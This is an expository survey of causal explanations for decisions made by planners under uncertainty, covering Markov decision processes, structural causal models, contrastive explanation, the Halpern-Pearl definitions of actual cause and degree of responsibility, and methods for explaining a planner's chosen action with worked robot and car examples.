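# Causal explanations of decisions planned under uncertainty

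## Planning under uncertainty, causal models and "why" questions

A planner is a program that chooses actions before they are carried out, such as which route a delivery robot will take or when an automated car will change lanes. When the results of those actions are uncertain, the planner has to weigh the possible results by their probabilities. A causal explanation of such a decision answers "why did it do that?" by naming what made a difference to the decision, such as the state of the road or the reward that the designers attached to arriving early. The subject draws on decision theory, the theory of causation and the psychology of explanation, and a newcomer needs a little of each.

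*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of an automated car that has stopped behind a truck for a long time. From the back seat, the passenger cannot tell whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or experiencing a technical fault.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model here is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent (the robot, or the car's software) moves through a series of states. At each step it knows exactly which state it is in, but not where its next action will take it. Nashed and colleagues write an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, d, \gamma \rangle$:

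- $S$ is a finite set of states. A state usually breaks down into *state factors*, variables such as the car's lane or its distance to the next car, and one value for each factor picks out one state.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward, a number, that the agent collects on that move.
- $d$ gives the probability of starting in each state.
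- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a later reward count for less than the same reward now.

("Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.)

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state or, if the agent randomises, the probability of each action. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. To solve an MDP is to find a policy whose value is as high as possible from every state at once, and the values of such a policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

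$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \big(\gamma V^*(s') + R(s,a,s')\big)\, T(s,a,s')$$

For each action, the equation averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state over the states the action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of the current state is the highest of these averages. $V^*$ appears on both sides because a state's value depends on the values of the states that may follow it. Once the values are known, the policy is easy to find, since the agent only has to take the action that achieves the maximum.

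Most of what follows uses the example of a robot at a fork on its way to a depot. The short path earns 10 if the robot gets through and 0 if it fails. The robot gets through with probability 0.7 when the ground is dry and 0.5 when it is wet. The long path always earns 6. The robot sees the weather before it chooses, so weather is a state factor. The trip ends after this one choice, so there is no future value to discount.

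| Weather | Short path | Long path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 6 | short |
| Wet | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 6 | long |

So $V^*(\text{dry}) = 7$ and $V^*(\text{wet}) = 6$, and the best choice changes where the chance of success on the short path crosses 0.6. Adding an earlier step shows how the recursion works. Suppose the robot starts in a garage, drives to the fork for no reward, and finds dry or wet ground there with equal probability. The value of the garage is then $\gamma(0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 6) = 6.5\gamma$, which assumes that the robot will choose optimally at the fork whether the ground is dry or wet.

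### Seeing a variable and setting it

An MDP is enough to compute a decision, but explaining the decision also requires an account of what depends on what. The usual tool for this is the structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines an SCM by four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; internal (or "endogenous") variables; a function for each internal variable, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the internal variables.

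For the robot, let the background consist of a fair coin $U_1$ and a number $U_2$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which stands for everything about the ground and the wheels that nobody measures (a low number is good luck). The internal variables are the weather $W$, the path $A$ and the reward $Y$:

- $W \leftarrow$ dry if $U_1$ is heads, otherwise wet.
- $A \leftarrow$ short if $W$ is dry, otherwise long.
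- $Y \leftarrow 6$ if $A$ is long. If $A$ is short, $Y \leftarrow 10$ when $U_2$ is below 0.7 (dry) or 0.5 (wet), and 0 otherwise.

The line for $A$ is the robot's policy. Each arrow runs in only one direction, so changing the path changes the reward, but changing the final reward does not affect the path.

If someone watches many trips and averages the reward on the short path, the result is 7, because the robot only takes that path when the ground is dry. Now suppose someone makes the robot take the short path every time. In the model, this *intervention* replaces the line for $A$ with "$A \leftarrow$ short" and leaves the other lines unchanged. The average reward is then $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 5 = 6$. In the usual notation, $E[Y \mid A = \text{short}] = 7$ but $E[Y \mid do(A = \text{short})] = 6$. The two differ because the observed average reflects both the effect of the path and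 the conditions under which the robot chose it.

The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking, so that someone who goes by observed outcomes picks the worse option. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 only if it is below $0.4 - \Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the clinic's records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, because they are all too old. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, the recovery rates would be 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0.

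Explanations of decisions can also mistake correlation for causation. The robot always takes the long path on days when people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day would not change its route. A causal explanation has to cite something that would make a difference to the decision if someone changed it.

The modeller partly chooses what goes in the background. Nashed and colleagues give the example of oxygen in a house fire. A complete model of combustion needs oxygen, but hardly anyone wants to hear that it caused the fire, so the modeller can place it in the background, where it is no longer a candidate cause. They call the background the "context" and use it for conditions held fixed in a given scenario, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues mostly use the background for random factors that the learner cannot see. Both usages are legitimate, and it is easy to switch between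 them without noticing.

### Three different questions

On a dry day the robot takes the short path and fails. Whoever collects it might want to know any of the following.

*Why did the robot take the short path and not the long one?* This question is about the decision. The answer is in the planner's calculation, 7 against 6, and its inputs, which were the dry ground, the reward of 10 and the odds. All of this was in place before the robot moved.

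The question *Why did it fail?* is about the outcome, and its answer is about the world. The robot was on the short path and $U_2$ was 0.7 or higher, which in real life means something like a patch of loose gravel.

An answer to "What would have happened otherwise?" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen. For example, had the robot gone the long way, it would have earned 6. A harder question is whether it would have got through on the short path had the ground been wet. Before the trip, the best answer is a probability of 0.5. After the trip, the robot's failure shows that $U_2$ was at least 0.7. If we keep $U_2$ in that range, change the weather to wet and run the functions again, the robot fails for certain. In general, we answer a counterfactual question by using what happened to narrow down the background variables,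 changing the variable in question, and recomputing the rest.

However, the certainty came from the SCM, not the MDP. If luck on dry ground and luck on wet ground were two separate draws, the transition probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.5 and the robot would still make the same choices, but the counterfactual answer would go back to 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same numbers in the MDP but give different answers about what would have happened. Bareinboim and colleagues explain this with a hierarchy of three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about doing, while whether the hard braking prevented the accident is a question about imagining. The transition probabilities and rewards of a standard MDP describe only one layer, either seeing or doing, while an SCM supports all three.

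When actions have uncertain results, the reasons for a decision may not explain its outcome. If the results were certain and the planner's model were right, the robot would choose a path because of what was going to happen on it, and the facts behind the choice would also go a long way towards explaining the result. With uncertain results, "7 is more than 6" is as good a reason for taking the short path on the three dry trips in ten that fail as on the seven that succeed, so it cannot explain a failure. Someone standing next to the failed robot who is told that the short path was the better bet has heard something true, but may still be dissatisfied because they were asking about the gravel. A poor decision can also turn out well. A person who overrides the robot on a wet day and sends it down the short path will earn 10 half the time and seem to have chosen well, even though the short path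 averages 5 and the robot's choice would have earned 6.

In practice the model is also imperfect, which widens the gap. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, treat the separation between deciding and executing as a core characteristic of many of these problems, and ask how to account for events the agent's model did not capture, such as unexpected side effects. If a fallen tree blocks the short path and the model contains no trees, the tree is the main explanation for the failure but had no part in the choice. Baier and colleagues also doubt that methods built for one-off decisions are enough for sequential ones. Feature attribution, which scores how strongly each input swayed an output, may reveal what influenced the choice of an action, but it does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with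 the consequences.

### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology to find out what people consider a good explanation. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions instead. His most influential point is that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. The foil is an alternative to P, whereas the counterfactual used to test a cause is an alternative to that cause.

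Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "she was hot" is good if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Likewise, "it had a parcel to deliver" explains why the robot left the garage, but not why it took the short path rather than the long one, because both paths lead to the depot.

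Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every "why" question has a foil. They recognise contrasts within one object (why short rather than long?), between objects (why did this robot go short while that one went long?) and over time (why short today and long yesterday?), but hold that some questions are about a plain fact and call for an unbroken causal chain. They think people ask plain-fact questions mostly out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. This seems right, and it makes Miller's claim that people request *only* contrastive explanations look too strong. The objection may not matter much for planners, as someone surprised by a robot had usually expected it to do something else, and that something is the foil.

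Miller's review also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number and treat these as the explanation. Contrast makes this easier because only the differences between fact and foil matter. For example, mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", without describing the wings or eyes. He adds that explanation is social, a part of conversation that depends on what the explainer thinks the other person already believes. Printing out a causal chain is therefore not enough to explain something, especially to a layperson.

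Miller's finding that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes is more awkward for this subject, because the robot's choice does rest on a probability (if it were 0.55 instead of 0.7, the robot would go the long way). Miller does not deny that probabilities matter to the truth of an explanation, but he argues that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it. So "the ground is dry and the wheels will grip" should satisfy people more than "the chance of success is 0.7". Most of the evidence comes from people explaining things to people. Extending it to machines relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and needs its own experiments.

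### From the question to the answer

Nashed and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure, which they credit to a close reading of Miller even though he never spells it out. A system that explains a decision has to:

1. settle the question, that is, determine the fact and the foil;
2. find the causes, of which there may be many correct ones;
3. select the few that are worth telling this person;
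4. express them in speech, text or images.

On the dry day, the fact is that the robot took the short path, and the foil is the long path. Candidate causes are easy to find by asking what would have changed the robot's choice. It would have taken the long path if the ground had been wet, the reward for success had been below about 8.6 (6 divided by 0.7), the long path had been worth more than 7, or the chance of success had been below 0.6. These candidates overlap, since the weather affects the choice only through the chance of success. Deciding properly what counts as a cause takes a formal test, and the best known is that of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Which causes to select then depends on the listener. Someone who knows the pay-offs but has not looked outside needs only the weather, so the robot can display "I took the short path because the ground was dry."

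Nashed and colleagues describe each of these steps as a hard open research problem. Their work deals mainly with finding causes and to some extent with selecting them. They assume that the fact and foil are given, and they fill in sentence templates at the end without claiming that the wording is good. Taking the question as given is a bigger simplification than it may look. If the person beside the robot wanted to know why it failed, "because the ground was dry" would correctly answer a different question.

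## What makes a fact a cause of a chosen action

At the fork, the dry ground was a cause of the robot's choice because the robot would have chosen differently if the ground had been wet. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test works when a decision depends on one fact, but it fails when there are two good reasons for the same action.

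Suppose an automated car brakes if there is a pedestrian in the road or the light is red. Now suppose both are true, and the car brakes. It would have braked for either one alone, so by the but-for test neither was a cause, and the car seems to have braked for no reason. Cases like this should be common in planning, because a dangerous situation often has several features that would each justify the same cautious action.

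### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

The usual remedy is to apply the but-for test in circumstances slightly different from the real ones. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest down. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause.

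The car has the same structure. Let $P = 1$ mean that there is a pedestrian, $L = 1$ that the light is red, and $B = 1$ that the car brakes. $P$ and $L$ are state factors, and the line for $B$ is the policy: $B \leftarrow 1$ if $P = 1$ or $L = 1$, and 0 otherwise. Call the model $M$ and its context $u$, which here makes both $P$ and $L$ equal to 1. The expression $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ means that, in this model and context, $\varphi$ would be true if someone set $X$ to $x$. $X$ can stand for several variables at once. Then $X = x$ is an *actual cause* of the event $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions.

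- AC1: $(M,u) \models (X = x) \land \varphi$. The candidate cause and the event both really happened.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the internal variables into two groups, $Z$ (which includes $X$) and $W$, and there are values $x'$ and $w'$, such that
  - (a) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi$, and
  - (b) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W \leftarrow w', Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values.
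- AC3: $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test with some other variables changed first. AC2(b) limits those changes. In Halpern and Pearl's words, setting $W$ to $w'$ "should have no effect on $\varphi$" while $X$ keeps its actual value, even if one also resets any of the variables in $Z$ to their actual values. The limit is needed to exclude facts such as the car's radio being on. With no pedestrian and a green light, the car does not brake whether the radio is on or off, so "the radio was on" passes AC2(a). It fails AC2(b) because removing the pedestrian and the red light stops the braking even with the radio on.

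To test the pedestrian, put the light in $W$ and change it to green:

- AC1 holds, since there was a pedestrian and the car braked.
- AC2(a) holds, since with no pedestrian and a green light the car does not brake.
- AC2(b) holds, since with a pedestrian and a green light the car brakes. $Z$ contains only $P$ and $B$, and putting them back to 1 changes nothing.
- AC3 holds, since the candidate is a single variable.

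The pedestrian is therefore an actual cause, and by the same argument so is the red light. A set of values that meets AC1 and AC2 is a *weak cause*, even if it includes unnecessary values. For example, "There was a pedestrian and the radio was on" is a weak cause of the braking, but AC3 excludes the radio.

The *witness set* is the set of variables that have to change before the dependence appears. For the pedestrian, it contains only the light.

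### Degrees of responsibility

The size of the witness set says something about how much the event hung on the cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a score. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the event depends on the cause, the cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that is not a cause scores 0. The pedestrian needs one change, so it scores 1/2, and so does the red light. If a barrier across the road were a third sufficient reason, each would score 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's own example is an election. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. When the vote is 6–5, each of the six scores 1.

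If the rule instead makes the car brake only when there is a pedestrian *and* the light is red, both facts are but-for causes, because the car would have driven on if either were absent. Each scores 1 because no other variable has to change. Responsibility measures how close the event was to depending on a given cause alone, rather than that cause's share of a fixed total, so the two scores can add up to 2.

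Some evidence suggests that people judge in a similar way. Miller reports experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. The Chockler-Halpern model predicted their answers better than either a simple counterfactual model or one that scored players by how far off their own counts were. But the participants were judging people in a game, which is quite different from judging the inputs of a planner.

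### Three versions of the definition

The conditions above date from 2001, and Halpern and Pearl have since found reasons to change them, including a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl about a firing squad. A similar example works for the car. Suppose it brakes if the light is red, or if someone is standing at the kerb and steps out. The light is red, and someone is standing at the kerb but stays there. That person had nothing to do with the braking. Under the 2001 conditions, however, their standing there is a cause, because if the light were green and anyone at the kerb would step out, the braking would depend on whether anyone was there.

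The 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations* closes this loophole with a stricter AC2(b). The event now has to survive a change to *any subset* of the witness variables, where the 2001 version only considered changing them all together:

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x, W' \leftarrow w', Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi \quad \text{for all } W' \subseteq W \text{ and } Z' \subseteq Z$$

If the light turns green and the person stays at the kerb, the car does not brake, so the person at the kerb fails the test.

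Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made a more drastic change. His modified version does not let witness variables take any value they did not actually have. One may hold them at their actual values $w$ while changing the candidate cause, and that is all:

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

AC2(b) is then unnecessary, because holding variables at the values they already have cannot change anything. Under the original braking rule, the light has to stay red when the pedestrian is removed, so the car still brakes. Neither the pedestrian nor the light is a cause on its own. The pair is the only cause, because the car drives on if both are gone. The pedestrian is therefore *part of a cause*.

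| Rule and situation | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a pedestrian or a red light; both present | pedestrian; light | pedestrian; light | the pair only |
| Brakes only for both together; both present | pedestrian; light | pedestrian; light | pedestrian; light |
| Brakes for a red light, or for someone at the kerb who steps out; light red, person stays put | light; person at the kerb | light | light |

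Halpern sees merit in both answers to the first row. It is natural to call the pedestrian a cause and not just part of one, but the older versions give the same causes for the first two rules, which are quite different. He thinks one can show at most that a definition is useful, not that it is right. All the versions agree on single but-for causes.

The older versions seem workable for explaining a planner if used with the responsibility score, since the scores of 1/2 and 1 distinguish the two rules. The score does not carry over directly to the modified version, where witness variables never change, so there are no changes to count. A program that ranks causes by responsibility, or by an average of those scores over witness sets, therefore needs one of the older versions or a new formula.

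### When one reason gets in first

All the versions give the same answer in another kind of case where the but-for test fails. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example closer to automated decisions. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. She would still have been rejected if she had been a man, because of her low score, or if her score had been better, because the bank would not have looked at it. Neither her gender nor her credit therefore passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan.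 Her gender was therefore the cause of the rejection, and her credit played no part.

The car would work like this if its software looked for pedestrians first and read the light only when the road was clear. The model then needs another variable for whether the light triggered the brakes, which it did not do on this evening. The pedestrian is now the only cause of the braking. Whether the car brakes depends on the light only if the pedestrian is removed. But AC2(b) also requires the car to brake when the pedestrian is removed, the light is unchanged, and the new variable keeps its actual value, that the light did not trigger the brakes. The car doesn't brake in that case, so the light is not a cause.

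Responsibility is less stable here. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a score of 1/2 by supposing that Billy doesn't throw, so that the breakage depends on her. But one could also let Billy throw and hold fixed that his rock did not hit the bottle. That changes no actual values, so by their formula Suzy would score 1. They discuss excluding this setting as unreasonable, since it means that Billy misses, although he is assumed never to miss. The score therefore depends on which imaginary situations one judges reasonable.

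### A cause is not yet an explanation

The conditions so far assume that the model and all the facts are known, but someone asking a question usually doesn't know all of this. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (Part II) therefore defines an explanation relative to what a person knows. Roughly, an explanation is something that the person is unsure of and that, if true, would be an actual cause in every situation she still considers possible.

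In an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, while someone who already knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. An explanation can therefore include part of the causal model as well as a fact. Similarly, a passenger who can see the red light but does not know the car's rule needs to hear that the car brakes at red lights.

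The arsonists show how far causes and explanations can come apart. If the fire needed both matches, each arsonist has responsibility 1, but naming one of them is not an explanation, because the listener will want to know who the accomplice was. If either match was enough, each arsonist scores only 1/2, and naming one of them does explain the fire. A program that reported only the single cause with the highest responsibility would therefore do worst where a decision needed several things at once. (Halpern and Pearl note that their definition of explanation would also work with another definition of cause in the same framework.)

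Ignorance also affects blame, which Chockler and Halpern define as the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what the agent knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can differ greatly from responsibility when the agent's beliefs are false. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a marksman who is mistakenly certain that he has the live bullet, so his blame is 1 given his own beliefs, while his responsibility is 0.

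### Causes that guarantee and causes that raise the odds

Halpern and Pearl start from one event that has already happened and look for what it depended on. An alternative is to look for what would guarantee the event. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for MDPs whose states break down into factors. It defines a cause as a smallest set of conditions on those factors that is sufficient for an effect, such as an electric taxi being likely to run out of battery.

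In the braking example, this definition gives the opposite results to Halpern's modified version. If either the pedestrian or the light is enough to make the car brake, each is a separate cause. If the car brakes only when both are present, only the pair is a cause. The definition summarises a policy well because its answer covers every state that meets the conditions, but it is less good at identifying what mattered on a particular occasion. Schmidt and colleagues aim to shrink large MDPs by merging states that share the same causes, but their method has to analyse the whole MDP before it finds any causes, which takes much more computation as the number of states grows.

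Another idea is that a cause raises the probability of its effect. Christel Baier and other computer scientists have developed this idea for MDPs (she is not the Baier of the previous section). In Schmidt and colleagues' summary of this work, a probabilistic cause is a set of states for which the probability of an effect goes up. One advantage of this definition is that it needs only the transition probabilities and a policy. The Halpern-Pearl conditions need a structural causal model, which the MDP does not determine when the event is an outcome such as the robot's failure.

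A fact can raise the probability of an action without having brought it about on a particular occasion. Suppose the car that looks for pedestrians first encounters pedestrians and red lights independently. Over many evenings, a red light makes braking more likely, so it is a probability-raising cause. But on the evening with the pedestrian, the car braked without checking the light, so the light did not bring about the braking.

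Another difficulty is that a fact can raise the probability of failure by changing which action is chosen, even if it makes that action safer. In the garage, where dry and wet ground are still equally likely, the robot's chance of failure is 0.15, since the long path never fails. Once the robot reaches a dry fork, the chance rises to 0.3. Dry ground causes this increase because it leads the robot to take the riskier short path. Yet dry ground is better for the wheels, since the robot fails on the short path with probability 0.3 when the ground is dry and 0.5 when it is wet.

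A compromise is to compare probabilities while holding some of the circumstances fixed. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, compute causes in this sense, using a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn. It has two requirements:

1. The cause and then the effect can both occur, with a probability above zero.
2. In every alternative scenario that lacks the cause but shares the chosen circumstances, the effect is less likely.

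Dry ground is no longer a cause of failure if one holds the robot's path fixed at "short", but it is a cause again if one holds nothing fixed. What one holds fixed therefore matters as much here as it did for Alice.

In one of their test cases, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a mountain, with noise in its movements. The probability that the car passes through one early state and fails is 0.345, against 0.15 that it fails without passing through that state, so being in that state is a cause of the failure. They find such causes by translating the problem into logical constraints for an automatic solver. Solving a simplified version first and adding detail only where needed saves up to 95% of the effort. They also apply the method to a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot.

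The number of possible witness sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, so instead of searching for a single one that works, Urbaniak and colleagues sample witness sets and average how much difference the candidate cause makes across them. They prove that, under certain conditions, this score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. However, sampling can miss a rare witness set, or many uninformative ones can dilute its effect on the average. The method also needs a trained causal model that can generate counterfactual outcomes, which an MDP alone does not provide.

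Which idea of cause to use depends on the question. "Why did it brake?" is about one decision, and if the policy is deterministic, the state determines the action, so the Halpern-Pearl conditions fit well. "What tends to lead to a crash?" is about outcomes across many possible runs, so the natural test is whether a fact raises the probability of a crash. "Why did this trip fail?" lies in between, and Fenton-Glynn's comparison is a reasonable choice when nobody can say how chance affected that trip. When actions have deterministic results and the question is which earlier actions achieved a goal, Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, offer a simpler test. They remove an opening stretch of the action history, along with any later actions that this makes impossible, and check whether the goal is still achieved. For example, if a robot never picks up a vase,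 it cannot drop it, so the vase stays whole.

### Do the verdicts depend on the choice of variables?

Which facts count as causes depends on the variables the modeller chooses, so two engineers who agree about everything the car does could disagree about why it braked. This is a serious objection to the whole approach. In the earlier example, the car brakes for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for "there is a pedestrian and the light is not red", and the car now brakes if the light is red or the new variable is 1. The car behaves exactly as before in every situation, but as Halpern shows with a forest fire of the same form, the light is now the only cause under all three versions of the definition, and the pedestrian is not even part of a cause. If the modeller instead adds variables for "pedestrian only", "light only" and "both", the pedestrian and the light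 become separate causes even under the modified version.

Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on the model's variables, and they think it should. In one of their examples, flipping a railway switch sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin further on. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if a single variable records which track it took, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. They argue that the second model describes a different situation, in which one track could fail without the other. This argument is somewhat convincing for a planner, because someone can check whether its software reads the light first. It is less convincing for variables that describe the road, because no code determines how finely to divide it.

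The reply also allows far-fetched possibilities. Fred loses a finger in a factory machine, surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works. The accident did not cause the finger to work. But if the model includes a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut the finger off and throw it away, but was not, the accident becomes a cause of Fred's having a working finger, because it would have put Fred in the hospital before the loan shark could reach him. Halpern and Pearl would include the loan shark only if he was a reasonable possibility. Since that makes reasonableness all or nothing, they also suggest ranking situations by how surprising they are.

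Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, took this further, arguing that causation involves more than the structural equations and adding a theory of what is normal. In the version he developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an imaginary situation that is less normal than what actually happened cannot show that something is a cause. This rules out the lurking loan shark and the blocked right track, which could otherwise make flipping the switch a cause of the train's arrival. The car's braking keeps both its causes, because a clear road and a green light are normal. Urbaniak and colleagues' averages allow a softer version, in which abnormal circumstances count for less instead of not at all.

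Normality does not always help. As Halpern recounts, Schumacher pointed out in 2014 that the older versions make flipping the switch a cause of the train *not* arriving when both tracks are blocked. Flipping it would have mattered if the right track had been clear, and normality cannot rule out that possibility because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified version avoids this result without normality, because it requires both tracks to stay blocked. But if the model has separate variables for the train going left and the train going right, flipping the switch becomes a cause of arrival even under the modified version. Halpern then needs normality again to exclude the case where the train does not go right even though the switch sends it right.

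An MDP already contains probabilities that a modeller could use to rank states by how normal they are, so this repair seems to need little extra work for planners. But Schumacher's case suggests that it would work less well the more unusual the actual situation is, because fewer alternatives are then less normal than the actual situation. This is a problem because people mostly ask for explanations when something unusual has happened.

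## A causal model of the planner's own calculation

A planner's calculation already has defined variables, whereas engineers may disagree about how to divide a road into variables. The program takes in rewards and transition probabilities, computes a value for each state and selects an action. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) proposed building a causal model of this calculation instead of the road. The model's variables are the quantities in the program, its arrows follow the order in which the program computes them, and the event to explain is the selected action. The 2025 journal version sets out the method more fully.

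An MDP determines a structural causal model for the robot's choice, because the model's equations are the ones the planner solves. It does not determine one for outcomes such as the robot's failure, which would require knowing physical details such as how the wheels grip the ground. But an explanation of the choice covers only the numbers that the planner used. Suppose the planner puts the chance of success on the short path at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. "Because the chance of success is above 0.6" then gives the right reason for the choice but describes the path incorrectly. It would be safer for the robot to display "because I estimated the chance at above 0.6".

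### Looking up an action in a fixed policy

Nashed and colleagues build two causal models. The state-factor model describes an agent that looks up its action in a finished policy. Its internal variables are the state factors, the states and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a true-or-false variable $[\pi(s) = a]$. The factors set the state, and the state sets the action. The rewards, transition probabilities, start distribution and discount factor are all in the background, so none of them can be a cause. (The 2022 version leaves the background empty, but the answers are the same because these quantities do not appear in the model's equations.)

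We can describe the robot's state with two factors, its location and the weather. On the dry day, the robot's state at the fork is "dry fork", which the policy maps to the short path. If we set the weather to wet, the state becomes "wet fork", which the policy maps to the long path. So the dry weather is a cause of the choice. Nashed and colleagues call this an *F-type* explanation because it cites state factors.

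No planning happens in this model, so it works for any policy, including a bad one. It shows what the action depends on, but not why that dependence makes sense. If a programmer had mixed up the two entries, so that the robot went the long way on dry ground and the short way on wet ground, the weather would still be the cause of its choice.

The robot's location is also a cause, since in the garage it would have driven to the fork instead. This is a poor answer to "why short and not long?", and it gets through because of how Nashed and colleagues write the question:

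$$\varphi = \langle [\pi(s) = \text{short}],\ [\pi(s) = \text{long}] \rangle = \langle \text{True}, \text{False} \rangle$$

They note that this is somewhat redundant for a deterministic policy, because a robot that takes the short path is not also taking the long one. But it means that the foil does not affect what counts as a cause, since anything that would have stopped the robot from taking the short path qualifies, even if the robot would not have taken the long path instead. Requiring the imagined change to produce the foil would exclude the location as a cause and keep the weather.

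### Working out the policy

The planning model goes back a step, to the calculation that produces the policy. Its internal variables are the rewards, the transition probabilities, the values and the actions. Only the discount factor $\gamma$ is in the background, because the calculation needs it but people are unlikely to want it named as a cause. The current state is fixed, and when the agent moves to a new state, the program builds a new graph. The equations split the Bellman optimality equation in two, with $Q(s,a)$ as the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$,

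$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$. (Nashed and colleagues print the rule for choosing the action without the reward term. This is probably a slip, since their equation for $V$ includes it, and without it the robot's two paths would tie at zero.)

At the dry fork, let $p$ be the chance of success on the short path, $r$ the reward for success, $f$ the reward for failure and $\ell$ the reward for the long path. The robot takes the short path if

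$$p\,r + (1-p)\,f > \ell$$

The actual numbers are $p = 0.7$, $r = 10$, $f = 0$ and $\ell = 6$. Changing one at a time and solving again gives the causes:

- A *T-type* explanation cites transition probabilities. The robot took the short path because $p$ was above 0.6. Changing $p$ means changing two probabilities at once, since success and failure have to add up to 1.
- An *R-type* explanation cites rewards. The robot took the short path because the parcel was worth more than $6/0.7$, or about 8.57. It is equally correct that the long path was worth less than 7, or that failure cost less than about 3.33.

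Whether the reward for failure is a cause depends on which rewards the modeller allows. If rewards can only range from 0 to 10, the reward for failure is already at the minimum, and raising it only makes the short path more attractive, so it is not a cause. Similarly, in an example by Nashed and colleagues where rewards range from −100 to 100, a goal worth 100 is not a cause of the agent's heading away from it, because no allowed reward is higher.

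A *V-type* explanation cites a future state and its value. For example, suppose the robot receives the payment of 10 one step later, when it is already at the depot, and there is no discounting. The depot is then a likely next state from the fork and has a value of 10. If that value were below 8.57, the robot would take the long path. The threshold is the same as for the reward because the depot's value comes from a single payment. If more jobs were waiting there, its value would be the sum of many rewards.

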